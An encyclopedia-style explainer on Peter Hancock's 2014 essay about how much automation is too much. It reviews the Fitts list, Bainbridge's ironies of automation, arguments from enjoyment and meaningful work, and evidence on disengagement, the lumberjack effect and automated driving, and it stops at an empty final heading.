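# Peter A. Hancock's "Automation: how much is too much?" (2014)

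## What is the paper, and what debate did it join?

*Automation: how much is too much?* (2014) is a six-page essay by the psychologist Peter A. Hancock about which tasks people should hand over to machines. It belongs to human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people work with tools and machines and how to design both to suit people. In that field, automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person used to do, within limits its designers set in advance. Hancock complained that designers ask whether they can automate a task when they should ask whether they ought to.

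Hancock has held a research chair at the University of Central Florida since 2001, in the psychology department and the Institute for Simulation and Training. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1983 doctorate in human performance from the University of Illinois and two terms as president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. In 2011, a group within that society recognised him as a pioneer of research on how people interact with automation. He and several colleagues later wrote a short history of the subject, *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013).

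The essay appeared in *Ergonomics*, volume 57, issue 3, pages 449 to 454. Hancock thanked John Senders, a veteran researcher on attention and human error, for comments on an earlier version. He wrote the essay for a special issue on "Beyond Human-Centred Automation", as the theme is given in the journal's list of *Special issues*. Grote, Weyer and Stanton's *Beyond human-centred automation* (2014), an editorial on people and machines in "multi-layered networks", introduced the theme. "Human-centred" was already an established term. Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) had set out the concept for NASA, with guidelines for aircraft.

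Hancock described his method as "synthetic." He brought together existing ideas and examples and ran no experiment. He gave his major finding as "it depends?"

### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation, the design decision about which parts of a job go to people and which to machines, is a problem nearly as old as the field. Discussions of it usually start from a 1951 report on air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors were planning a research programme for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Before choosing what to study, they had to consider how much of the control work people should do at all.

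They wrote eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day, and later researchers named these statements the Fitts list. They judged that people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing information for long periods and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. They judged that machines were faster, more powerful and better at routine work, deduction, short-term storage and doing several things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person.

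Fitts and his co-authors hedged the comparison because nobody could foresee what later machines would do. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (2015), de Winter and Hancock put the eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. These groups rated machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, which Fitts had assigned to people. The survey measured beliefs about machines, not their abilities. Still, it points to a difficulty with the recipe, which shrinks the human share of the work each time machines improve and sets no point at which to stop.

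Critics went further and rejected the comparison between people and machines. Fitts himself conceded in 1962 that trying to make a list had been a trap. Jordan argued in 1963 that once a designer describes a person's work in terms that fit a machine, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it, and the person becomes unnecessary. He wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary. Hancock and his colleague Scallen objected in 1996 that designers never know enough about a job in advance to divide it between people and machines item by item.

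One alternative is to change the division of labour during the work. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, discussed "cycling", in which control of a task alternates between person and machine. He considered it a problematic long-term strategy because of the burden on the person each time they have to assume, give up or resume manual control.

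### Levels of automation

A designer can also split a single task between a person and a machine. The level of automation is how much of the task the machine does, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The engineer David Kaber, whose critique of such scales features in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, traced them to 1978 work by Sheridan and Verplank. Fitts and his co-authors had already sketched a rough version for air traffic control. It ran from fully automatic control, to automatic control with a human monitor, to semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, to human control with machines helping to gather and display data.

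The experiment in Hancock's 2013 paper illustrates the levels of automation in one flying task. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulated mission that consisted of tracking, monitoring and targeting. Targeting meant identifying a target, selecting a weapon and releasing it. At the manual level the pilot did all the targeting, at the partial level the pilot and the computer shared it, and at the full level the computer handled it, starting with identifying the target. Hancock automated only the targeting, so even at the "full" level the pilots still tracked and monitored by hand.

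### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what kind of job automation leaves for people. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. The job is mostly to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

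Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge pointed to studies of operators who had to move a process to a new output level. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly and quickly, while under inexperienced operators it swung around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like the inexperienced group. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than running it normally.

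Knowledge decays too, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

More immediately, automation also leaves operators less aware of what the system is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to get a feel for the process. A person who must intervene suddenly has had no such preparation, and so lacks what researchers now call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to come next.

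Monitoring an automated system is also hard. By 1950, Norman Mackworth had run experiments on the limits of vigilance, which means staying alert over a long period for signals that are rare or hard to notice. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator cannot check them as they happen.

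Bainbridge therefore agreed with other writers that the Fitts list was "no longer sufficient". The list gave no guidance on how to keep operators skilled and motivated, and taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. But no instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

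Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies, some of which found benefits from automation. Ephrath and Young had found that performance was better under manual control when managing a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concluded that machine help is most useful when the workload is high. Fitts and his co-authors had already made part of her diagnosis. They had urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and had remarked that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand.

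Later writers found the same problems in newer machines. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three areas of technology and found that computers had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In cars, the problem arises at intermediate levels of automation, where the vehicle drives and the driver must monitor it and be ready to intervene. *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, an editorial for a journal's special issue, calls this "the worst of all worlds", because proper monitoring can be more demanding than driving and does not free the driver to do anything else. In *Ergonomics* (2023), Mica Endsley considered Bainbridge's warnings still relevant to artificial intelligence.

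### "Can" and "should" before 2014

Bainbridge mostly asked how to automate well. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry had already asked whether to automate at all. Their paper appeared in the journal that would later publish Hancock's essay. They doubted that automating a function always makes flying safer, and saw some reason to believe that cockpit automation "may have already passed its optimum point". They also described whether to automate as an age-old question in human factors, on which system designers had few guidelines.

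Both men then worked on a NASA–industry workshop, which Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues reported in *Human factors of flight-deck automation*, published in *Ergonomics* in 1983. Microprocessors had made it possible to automate many functions that airline pilots performed by hand, and the participants discussed whether designers should always do so. Three decades later, Hancock centred his essay on the same contrast between what can be automated and what should be.

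The point was already familiar by 2009, when Young, in *The role of the human in future systems*, jokingly compared it to a speech in Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park*. In the speech, the mathematician Ian Malcolm criticises scientists for thinking about whether they can do something and not whether they should. Young noted that influential ergonomists had made the same criticism of automation designers, and he cited Wiener and Curry and a 1987 paper by Parasuraman. He agreed that nobody should build technology merely for its own sake, but he thought ergonomics had since moved to a "somewhat more mature" view, in which researchers try to understand how people and automation can work together safely and effectively. He also thought that trying to hold back technological progress would be foolish and undesirable.

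Five years later Hancock wrote that "can we" still dominated. The two accounts are compatible if Young was describing what ergonomists thought and Hancock was describing what designers and their employers did, which seems the most likely reading. But Hancock was still reopening a question that at least one colleague thought the field had largely moved past.

He also changed the standard for deciding what counts as too much. When Wiener and Curry wrote of an optimum, they raised doubts about safety. Bainbridge mainly worried that operators would be unable to run or rescue the plant. She also took the operators' experience of the work seriously. Monitoring without the skill to take over was, in her words, "very boring but very responsible", and she knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. But she connected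 unhappiness at work to its practical consequences: stress leads to errors, and poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absenteeism. Wiener and Curry also included "psychosocial aspects" among the problem areas of automated flight, along with control, monitoring and warning systems.

For most of these writers, automation has gone too far when people and machines together perform worse than they would with less of it. Hancock instead asked how much automation is compatible with a good human life. He suggested that automating every technical function would eventually prove "anathema to the fundamental quality of human life". By that standard, people might still have reason to keep a task for themselves even if a machine could do it perfectly, with no loss of safety or output.

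## Why does Hancock say some things should not be automated?

In the abstract of his 2014 essay, Hancock complained of a "headlong rush to automate" and discussed "tasks, pursuits and past-times" that designers might excuse from it. His argument runs in four steps:

1. Technical feasibility sets the agenda. Once engineers can automate a task, they or their employers tend to go ahead.
2. People find some activities worth doing for their own sake, apart from any result.
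3. A person who hands such an activity to a machine loses that worth, even if the machine gets the same result or a better one.
4. Unlimited automation would eventually reach these activities and make life worse, so people should keep some of them.

Hancock stated the first and last steps in similar terms in 2014. The middle two are a reconstruction. The conclusion does not follow without something like them, and two of his other essays, from 1997 and 2018, support them.

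Hancock objected to *unlimited* automation of *all* technical functions, and wrote only that some tasks should "potentially" be exempt. It doesn't follow that any particular task must be left to humans. For example, someone who loves both cooking and gardening might give up either one without much harm, but be badly off if they lost both.

This helps to explain why Hancock answered the question in his title with "it depends". There is no fixed limit up to which designers can automate, so somebody has to judge each case, and Hancock concluded that every decision about what to automate, and when, is "critical and fateful". "Fateful" seems too strong a word for one automatic door, unless the harm accumulates over many such decisions. Designers would then have no obvious reason to refuse any one of them, because none would ruin anybody's life by itself. Hancock did not ask for a ban. He ended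 by discussing the balance between people and their machines, which may cooperate or conflict.

### Enjoyment as a reason to keep a task

*On The Future of Work* (Hancock, 1997) had already made enjoyment a test of good design. Hancock argued that ergonomists should know what work is, since ergonomics means the laws of work. He thought the shift from physical to mental work, which his colleagues discussed a great deal, changed the form of the demand on the worker but not the idea that work is a demand. He proposed that the division between work and leisure would disappear, and that designers should make this an explicit aim. Any future interaction between people and systems that was not "intrinsically enjoyable" would then be poorly designed by definition.

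Hancock's 1997 standard is demanding, since a safe, fast and accurate control panel would fail it if nobody enjoyed using the panel. He wanted designers to make work enjoyable, while in 2014 he wanted them to consider leaving some activities unautomated. The two proposals complement each other, because a designer cannot make a task enjoyable for someone who no longer does it.

Hancock made the argument for general readers in *Don't automate the fun out of life*, published in The Conversation in January 2018. He imagined a robotic assistant that offers to go on holiday in its owner's place. The robot can fly as cargo, needs only electricity, won't get lost and speaks all the local languages, so the trip would be cheaper, safer and more efficient. Nobody would willingly accept, because the owner would miss the sights, sounds and flavours of the place.

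The holiday example works well because a holiday has no product apart from the experience of being there. Most tasks have value both as an experience and for what they produce. Someone who cooks dinner may enjoy the cooking, but the family also needs to eat, and a machine could provide the meal. For tasks like these, the example shows only that something may be lost, not how much the loss would matter.

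Hancock's elevator operator is a mixed case. A person with heavy bags or small children might prefer to ask someone else for the right floor, and a lonely passenger might welcome a smile or a shared grumble about the weather. Automating the job saves the building's owner a wage but puts the operator out of work. Much of the value lies in contact between people, and the passenger who enjoys it isn't the one doing the job, so the example widens the argument beyond activities that people do for their own sake.

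In 2018, Hancock proposed some exemptions from automation on moral grounds rather than because people enjoy the activity. He wrote that robots and their algorithms should not make life-and-death decisions, and that lethal autonomous weapons, such as independent armed drones, should not go much further. His reason was that most people believe only humans appreciate the moral importance of taking a life. He separately listed travel and other sources of happiness, learning and adventure as experiences that people tend to want for themselves. A designer could accept either exemption without the other.

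### The driver

Hancock's most developed example in 2018 was driving, which fits the four steps fairly well. Proponents promise that autonomous cars will be cheaper and more efficient than cars with human drivers, which makes the decision to build them look easy. But some people enjoy driving, and when the car takes over, they still reach their destination but no longer do the thing they enjoyed. Hancock wrote that automation turns an active participant into a "detached, distant observer". If this happens in one activity after another, people may lose "an entire joy of living" along with the joy of driving.

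Hancock described two other losses. Cars already isolate people from each other, and passengers who don't need to watch the road could become unaware of the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around them. They would then lose the sense of living in a shared space. Experiments can test the part of this prediction that concerns attention. People who drive for a living would also lose their jobs, which give them satisfaction and may be the only source of it for some.

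The example of the driver also shows a gap in the argument. The four steps cover what people lose when they hand over a task, but not what other people lose if it isn't automated. A tourist who refuses to send the robot harms nobody, but a driver who insists on driving may kill someone. If autonomous cars proved much safer, the pleasure of driving would be a poor reason to keep people driving in a crowded city. Autonomous cars could also help people who cannot drive because of age or disability.

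Hancock could reply that he never said enjoyment alone could rule out automation. In 2018 he wrote only that pleasure "needs to factor in the decision". That position is sensible but makes his argument less distinctive, because few people would deny that pleasure counts for something. It is harder to decide how much weight pleasure should have relative to safety, and Hancock's examples do not resolve this.

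### Drudgery

One objection is that much work is nothing like a holiday. David Spencer, an economist at Leeds University Business School, developed this objection most fully, though he did not discuss Hancock. In *Automation and Well-Being*, Spencer (2022) argued that machines can improve a job by taking over its repetitive or boring parts, which gives the worker more time for the rest. They can also shorten the working week. Spencer cited John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour week by 2030, and argued that people can use leisure to be creative and to do things for their own sake. If so, more automation could give people more time for the activities that Hancock wanted to protect.

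Workers seem to want this kind of help. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) collected 620 ratings from 202 US workers on 171 tasks in their own occupations. The workers rated how far each task felt pointless, unnecessary, embarrassing to explain, disconnected from their organisation's goals or done only for appearances, and how much they would want an AI system to do it. When perceived pointlessness was one standard deviation higher, the desire to hand the task over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Ratings could differ sharply within one job. For example, a nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' information and vital signs less so.

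Hancock accepted part of the objection, noting in 2018 that robots tended to do the repetitive, dangerous and dirty parts of work. But he worried that they would go on to take the jobs in which people find pride and enjoyment. Spencer shared this worry, arguing that automation can also remove tasks that workers value, speed up their work or reduce their autonomy.

Some evidence suggests that AI will automate more than drudgery. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extend worker ratings of 171 tasks to 10,131 tasks. They then used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks current or near-term AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up. These tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The tasks less exposed to AI involved more emotional awareness, relationship building and in-person contact.

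This is weaker support for Hancock than the title suggests. The researchers measured what AI could affect, but a system that speeds up a creative task may still leave the enjoyable part to the worker. They also counted average differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Using only the human ratings, they confirmed six of the seven differences but not the one for creativity. Still, the results make it hard to assume that automation will take the tedious tasks and leave the rewarding ones.

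In *Automation and Utopia*, the philosopher John Danaher (2019) argued that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hasten the day when it no longer needs human workers. But he also argued that automating life more generally threatens well-being and meaning. He therefore shared Hancock's fear about life as a whole but rejected it for paid work. His position relies on a fairly clear distinction between work and the rest of life, which Hancock wanted designers to remove.

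### Doing it by hand anyway

People are usually still free to do a task after it has been automated. They still bake bread and knit, although factories do both. Perhaps automation removes only the need to do a task, and people who enjoy it can carry on.

Danaher set out a formal version of this hope in a 2015 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The argument is that people who are free to choose how to spend their time will choose activities that give them more well-being and meaning. Technological unemployment would give them this freedom, so it should lead to better lives. Simon Longstaff of the Ethics Centre made the related point that people can do meaningful work without a job. For centuries, people (usually women) have raised children without being employed to do so, and elders and artists have sustained their cultures. On this view, a job is mainly a source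 of income.

Both arguments raise the question of money. Longstaff himself asked how society would fund the work that only humans can do once machines do most jobs. Spencer pointed to research showing that unemployed people lose skills, social contact and a sense of purpose, and concluded that a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would not replace what they had gained from work. However, he conceded that some of the distress of unemployment comes from the expectation that everyone should have a job, and that a generous basic income might reduce it. Studies of unemployment in societies where most adults work may therefore be a poor guide to what life would be like if few did.

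Hancock could also reply, using his own example, that nobody can choose to chat with an elevator operator in a building that no longer employs one. Some activities need other people to take part, or roads, buildings and institutions that accommodate them. Other activities change once they are optional. A volunteer who rows people across a river beside a new bridge can enjoy the rowing, but the passengers no longer depend on the boat, and being needed may have been part of what made the job worthwhile.

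The objection is therefore strong for solitary pursuits such as knitting, but much weaker for activities that depend on other people's participation or needs, including a good deal of paid work. Hancock's argument would be better if it concentrated on those activities.

### Who decides?

If some tasks should be exempt from automation, somebody has to choose them, and people disagree about what they enjoy. Some people like driving, for example, while others find it a tiresome commute. An expert who drew up one list for everybody would impose one set of tastes on people who don't share it.

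Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, measured some of this variation. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person considered one use from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted it to do nothing in 16.0% of the answers and everything in 15.0%, and the rest fell in between. Many people who wanted AI to do much of a task also wanted to approve the important decisions.

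People were most willing to hand over travel tasks and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. The travel tasks included booking a trip, which many people would probably be glad to leave to a machine while still wanting to go on the trip themselves, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hancock's holiday example.

The same survey gives modest support to the idea that people value doing things themselves. People who worried more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the link was weak: a one-point increase in this worry went with a drop of about 0.08 points in desired automation, while a one-point increase in trust in the AI agent went with a rise of about 0.47. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Pang and colleagues (2025) analyzed household and everyday activities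 and found that happiness and pain were better predictors than time spent of which activities people wanted robots to do.

Spencer argued that letting people choose for themselves isn't enough to solve the problem of authority. People adapt their preferences to bad conditions, so a worker with no better option may come to prefer a job that lacks meaning. Workers also often have no choice, because employers decide which technology to use and managers give the orders. Spencer wanted workers to have more say, through German-style works councils, profit-sharing or ownership of their firms.

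If employers automate to save money, the first step of Hancock's argument also needs correcting, because technical feasibility alone doesn't determine what they automate. People still do many tasks that a machine could do, because the machine would cost more. Ghia and colleagues observed that organisations often put technical feasibility or their own requirements first when they deploy AI, which suggests that feasibility and organisations' requirements both matter. Hancock's complaint still holds, since an employer who asks whether it can afford a machine is still not asking whether the people involved would be better off. But he may have addressed his advice to the wrong people, since the practitioners who design systems may have little power to refuse what an employer has ordered.

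### An answer without a threshold

"It depends" is a hard answer to use. A designer deciding whether to automate one more function learns only that the decision is important, and a company that had automated nearly everything could say that it, too, had considered each case. The argument also includes no threshold beyond which the accumulated losses are too great.

The question of how much automation is too much may have no numerical answer. The limit could depend on the activity and the person, just as the right amount of medicine depends on the drug and the patient. But doctors have more specific guidance than that, and designers need something comparable.

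Later writers have suggested criteria for deciding how far to automate a task. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) includes meaningfulness and enjoyment among them. It draws on a 2021 argument by Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm that full automation is almost certain to reduce a worker's sense of achievement in the task. With partial automation, the effect depends on what the worker still contributes and especially on how much autonomy they keep. Ghia and colleagues proposed using their measure of pointlessness alongside technical criteria, but warned that a task that feels pointless may still serve a purpose, such as accountability.

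With these criteria, a designer can at least ask whether the people who do a task value doing it, and what they would still contribute once it is automated. For the nurse, the answers might favour automating the records but not the interpretation of tests. They would not settle the matter if a machine interpreted the tests more accurately, because the designer would then have to weigh the nurse's satisfaction against the patient's health.

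## Does more automation make people disengage?

In his 2014 essay, Hancock makes a moral argument and also predicts that if designers build systems in which people rarely have to respond, "they will rarely respond when required". Young and Stanton (2023) quote the line with approval in *To automate or not to automate*. The prediction is about disengagement, the loss of attention or involvement when a person moves from doing a task to watching a machine do it.

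The essay reports no experiment, so the evidence has to come from other studies, including two that Hancock worked on in 2013. They measured attention, workload and performance, which are only indirect evidence of whether people lose a sense of purpose, since a bored operator may still perform well.

### Twelve pilots and a targeting computer

The twelve pilots in Hancock's 2013 experiment sat in a single-seat simulator built from a converted Agwagon, an agricultural aircraft. Their flying experience ranged from just under 100 hours to 5,500. For the tracking task, they steered along a path on the display. For the monitoring task, they watched five lights and four gauges and pressed a key whenever one left its normal state. Each target on the ground was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid and required a particular weapon.

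Each pilot flew five trials. The first, third and fifth lasted four minutes each, and the pilot did everything by hand. The second and fourth lasted six minutes each. Targeting was partially automated in one and fully automated in the other, in an order that varied between pilots. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Under full automation, the computer also fired. The pilots still had to watch it, because Hancock told them he would ask how many targets it had destroyed correctly. He had programmed it to choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial.

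Hancock expected full automation to give the best results on steering and monitoring. He also expected it to feel more demanding than partial automation, because the pilots would be responsible for a weapon they did not control.

The steering results matched his prediction. Pilots followed the path more accurately with automated targeting than without it (t(11) = 6.88, p < 0.01), and more accurately with full automation than with partial (t(11) = 2.25, p < 0.05). The paper gives a lower average error for manual trials (1.19) than for automated ones (1.37), but these two numbers are probably swapped, because the abstract, the graph's caption and the discussion all describe manual steering as worse.

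The monitoring results did not match. Pilots took an average of 3.28 seconds to respond to a light or gauge under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation (t(11) = 2.28, p < 0.05). Neither time differed significantly from the average in the manual trials.

Hancock thought the extra half-second came from pilots paying close attention to the targeting and less to the gauges, not from disengagement. Under partial automation, the computer did the searching and nothing could fire without the pilot's consent, so the pilot was free to look at the lights and gauges at the edge of the display. Under full automation, the computer might fire at any moment, so the pilot had to keep looking at the centre. The pilots' answers about the targets support this explanation, because they missed a wrong weapon only once.

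Pilots' ratings of their workload and mood did not differ significantly between conditions. Hancock suggested that the trials may have been too short, and that two extra minutes in the automated trials may have cancelled out the harder work in the manual ones.

The experiment is weak evidence about disengagement either way. With twelve pilots, a t value has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and both comparisons between partial and full automation only just did. Performance was also nearly perfect, which left little room for differences to show. Six minutes is much shorter than the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected people's watchfulness to fail.

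Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of the final decision to fire, and that automating "on every feasible occasion" is a poor rule. The second conclusion is easier to defend. Full automation gave better steering and partial automation gave faster monitoring, and Hancock admitted that it is hard to weigh these benefits against each other. In 2018 he made a better case for human control of weapons, on moral grounds.

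In the paper, Hancock anticipated his 2014 essay by writing that if pilots can do everything almost perfectly and without strain, the designer may have made the task too simple. He thought a good design should leave people opportunities for engagement and exploration, not just keep reducing the demands on them.

### Which part of the job to automate

Hancock also worked on a larger experiment, published the same year, on which part of a job to automate. Sixty students remotely operated a simulated ground robot in a town. They drove it along a set route, clicked on enemies in its video feed, and reported when icons on a map appeared, disappeared or moved. The work mostly strained their eyes. The computer could take over the driving for 29 of the students. For the other 31, it could play a sound whenever the map changed, but they still had to work out what had changed.

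The sound helped students detect changes on the map far more than the driving aid did. Students with the sound correctly reported 64% of changes when it was on and 44% when it was off, compared with 48% and 44% for students with the driving aid. This is unsurprising because the sound announced the events students had to detect. On the video feed, where neither aid pointed out the enemies, the two groups did not differ significantly.

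The students who no longer had to drive reported less effort and less time pressure than the group with the sound, and their heart rate was more variable, which usually indicates a lower workload. But they stayed as worried as they had been at the start, while the other group became less worried. The researchers concluded that the students who didn't drive had disengaged. Driving was the only task that needed continuous action, and without it they only had to watch for things and respond.

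That is plausible, but the students may just have been less busy. Performance usually declines over time when people lose vigilance, and theirs did not. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that automation helps most when it relieves the part of the job that is overloading the person.

### The lumberjack pattern

If automation makes people worse at stepping in, the harm should appear mainly when the automation fails. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation breaks down.

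Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them had helped write. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it took on a later stage. The stages were gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug.

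Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by each outcome. They then calculated how closely each outcome ranking matched the automation ranking, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
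| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only supplied or interpreted information with machines that also helped choose the action. The correlation there was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. The researchers suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of what is happening, which helps them take over.

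These numbers measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were, so a designer could not use them to calculate how much slower an operator would be after a failure.

The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the popular compromise of a medium level of automation, which some earlier researchers had recommended as a way to give people most of the benefit while keeping them involved. In the combined results, each increase in automation tended to add some risk, so no level offered the benefits without added risk. A designer would have to weigh the everyday gain against the harm from a failure, multiplied by its likelihood. A great deal of automation could be worth having in a machine that almost never fails, or whose failures do little harm, even if it leaves people poorly prepared to take over.

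### Students and professionals

The main objection to the lumberjack pattern is that the evidence comes mostly from experiments on students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. They concluded that the pattern might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that there was little evidence for it in complex work.

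They also doubted that real systems fit on a scale from less to more automation. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines gave their pilots rigid definitions of levels of automation and later dropped those definitions. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations, which can't all be ranked in a single order.

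Hancock's 2013 paper gives the objection some support. He found fewer effects among professional pilots than earlier studies had found among undergraduates. He warned that some, perhaps much, of what the field believed might come from temporary effects in people new to the task.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported results from licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack pattern. The predicted effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

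Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was software that guided operators through their procedures, and it never failed. The failure was in a valve in the plant. Working software might well help operators deal with a broken valve, but a designer can learn little from that about what they would do if the software broke down. The measure of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not their current values. The study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' answers about feeling "out of the loop" did fit the lumberjack pattern.

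In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. The criticism about the valve still seems enough to rule out treating their study as a refutation. But the flaws in their test of professionals do not show that professionals behave like students, and Wickens and colleagues themselves described the question as open.

Short experiments also cannot show whether people lose their skills over years of watching automation. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a review of six pitfalls of automation, found little experimental evidence that they do. A proper test would compare a group that used the automation for a long time with one that went without it, which is hard to arrange. There is better evidence that skills fade without practice. In one laboratory study, people who had learned to keep a model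 plane level and on course did worse for a while when they tried again one or two years later.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to office work. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* for what they might imply about software that automates business processes. Most of the research concerned physical control of equipment, often in emergencies. Vu and colleagues thought that some effects, such as the loss of knowledge through inactivity, could carry over to office work. But they also described a laboratory experiment in which people working with a far more capable machine felt that they contributed too little, and intervened more often than they needed to. These people had not disengaged but wanted something worthwhile to do, which is closer to the problem that concerned Hancock in 2014.

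### Cars and the limits of vigilance

Hancock applied his concerns to driving in *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, a 2019 article for *Ergonomics*. He noted that people already use fully automatic transport, such as lifts and airport trams. He was particularly concerned about who would be responsible when an automated car failed, and how such cars would change society. As in the 2014 essay, he called people "magnificently disqualified" for the job of watching a machine and taking over when it cannot cope.

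The journal published several replies. Salmon (2019), in *The horse has bolted!*, argued that human factors had to catch up with autonomous vehicles. De Winter, who had earlier surveyed opinions about the Fitts list with Hancock, thought that Hancock dwelt on the accidents automation might cause and left out the ones it might prevent. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, mostly through human error, and automatic emergency braking already prevents many crashes. De Winter admitted that he had presented the same one-sided view himself, and that there were not yet enough data to say whether partly automated cars were safer than ordinary ones.

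One of Hancock's arguments is that disengagement does not always increase danger. A driver who fails to see a stopped car ahead will hit it. If the car is driving itself, the same lapse leads to a crash only if the automation fails at the same moment. Suppose that drivers miss one hazard in 1,000 when they drive by hand, but one in ten when they supervise. If the automation handles 99% of hazards, supervised automation is as safe as manual driving, because one-tenth of one-hundredth is one-thousandth. If it handles 99.9%, supervised automation is ten times safer, even though drivers miss hazards a hundred times as often. The calculation assumes that drivers' lapses and the automation's failures are unrelated. If both tend to happen in the same conditions, such as darkness, the advantage shrinks.

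De Winter also questioned the evidence that people are poor monitors. In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, people watched a light move around a circle of 100 lamps and had to notice when it jumped two steps instead of one. They could miss the jump if they blinked. De Winter contrasted this with a 1963 experiment by Loeb and Binford, whose participants spent 100 minutes listening for a hiss slightly louder than the background noise. They missed about 70% of the signals when the hiss was 0.6 decibels louder, but only about 1% when it was 2.1 decibels louder. People can keep watch for a long time if the signals are clear enough.

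The experiment is a good reply to the claim that people cannot monitor, but it is less reassuring about cars. A listener hears a loud hiss whichever way they are facing, while a driver has to be looking at the road to see a stopped lorry. Some failures also give no clear signal, such as when a car misreads a lane marking and drifts. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument for better warnings than for trusting drivers to pay attention.

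Automation can make drivers more aware of their surroundings. De Winter and colleagues cited several studies in which it did, and suggested that drivers who do not have to steer have more attention to spare. The effect seems to depend on whether drivers have a reason to keep watching. Hancock's pilots knew that he would question them about the targets, but a commuter on a familiar motorway may have no such reason to pay attention.

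Hancock replied that he and his critics mostly agreed, and that the harder problem was influencing people outside the field. He sent the whole exchange to Elon Musk, whom de Winter had quoted complaining about press coverage of automation, but Musk had not replied by the time the journal went to press.

### All or nothing

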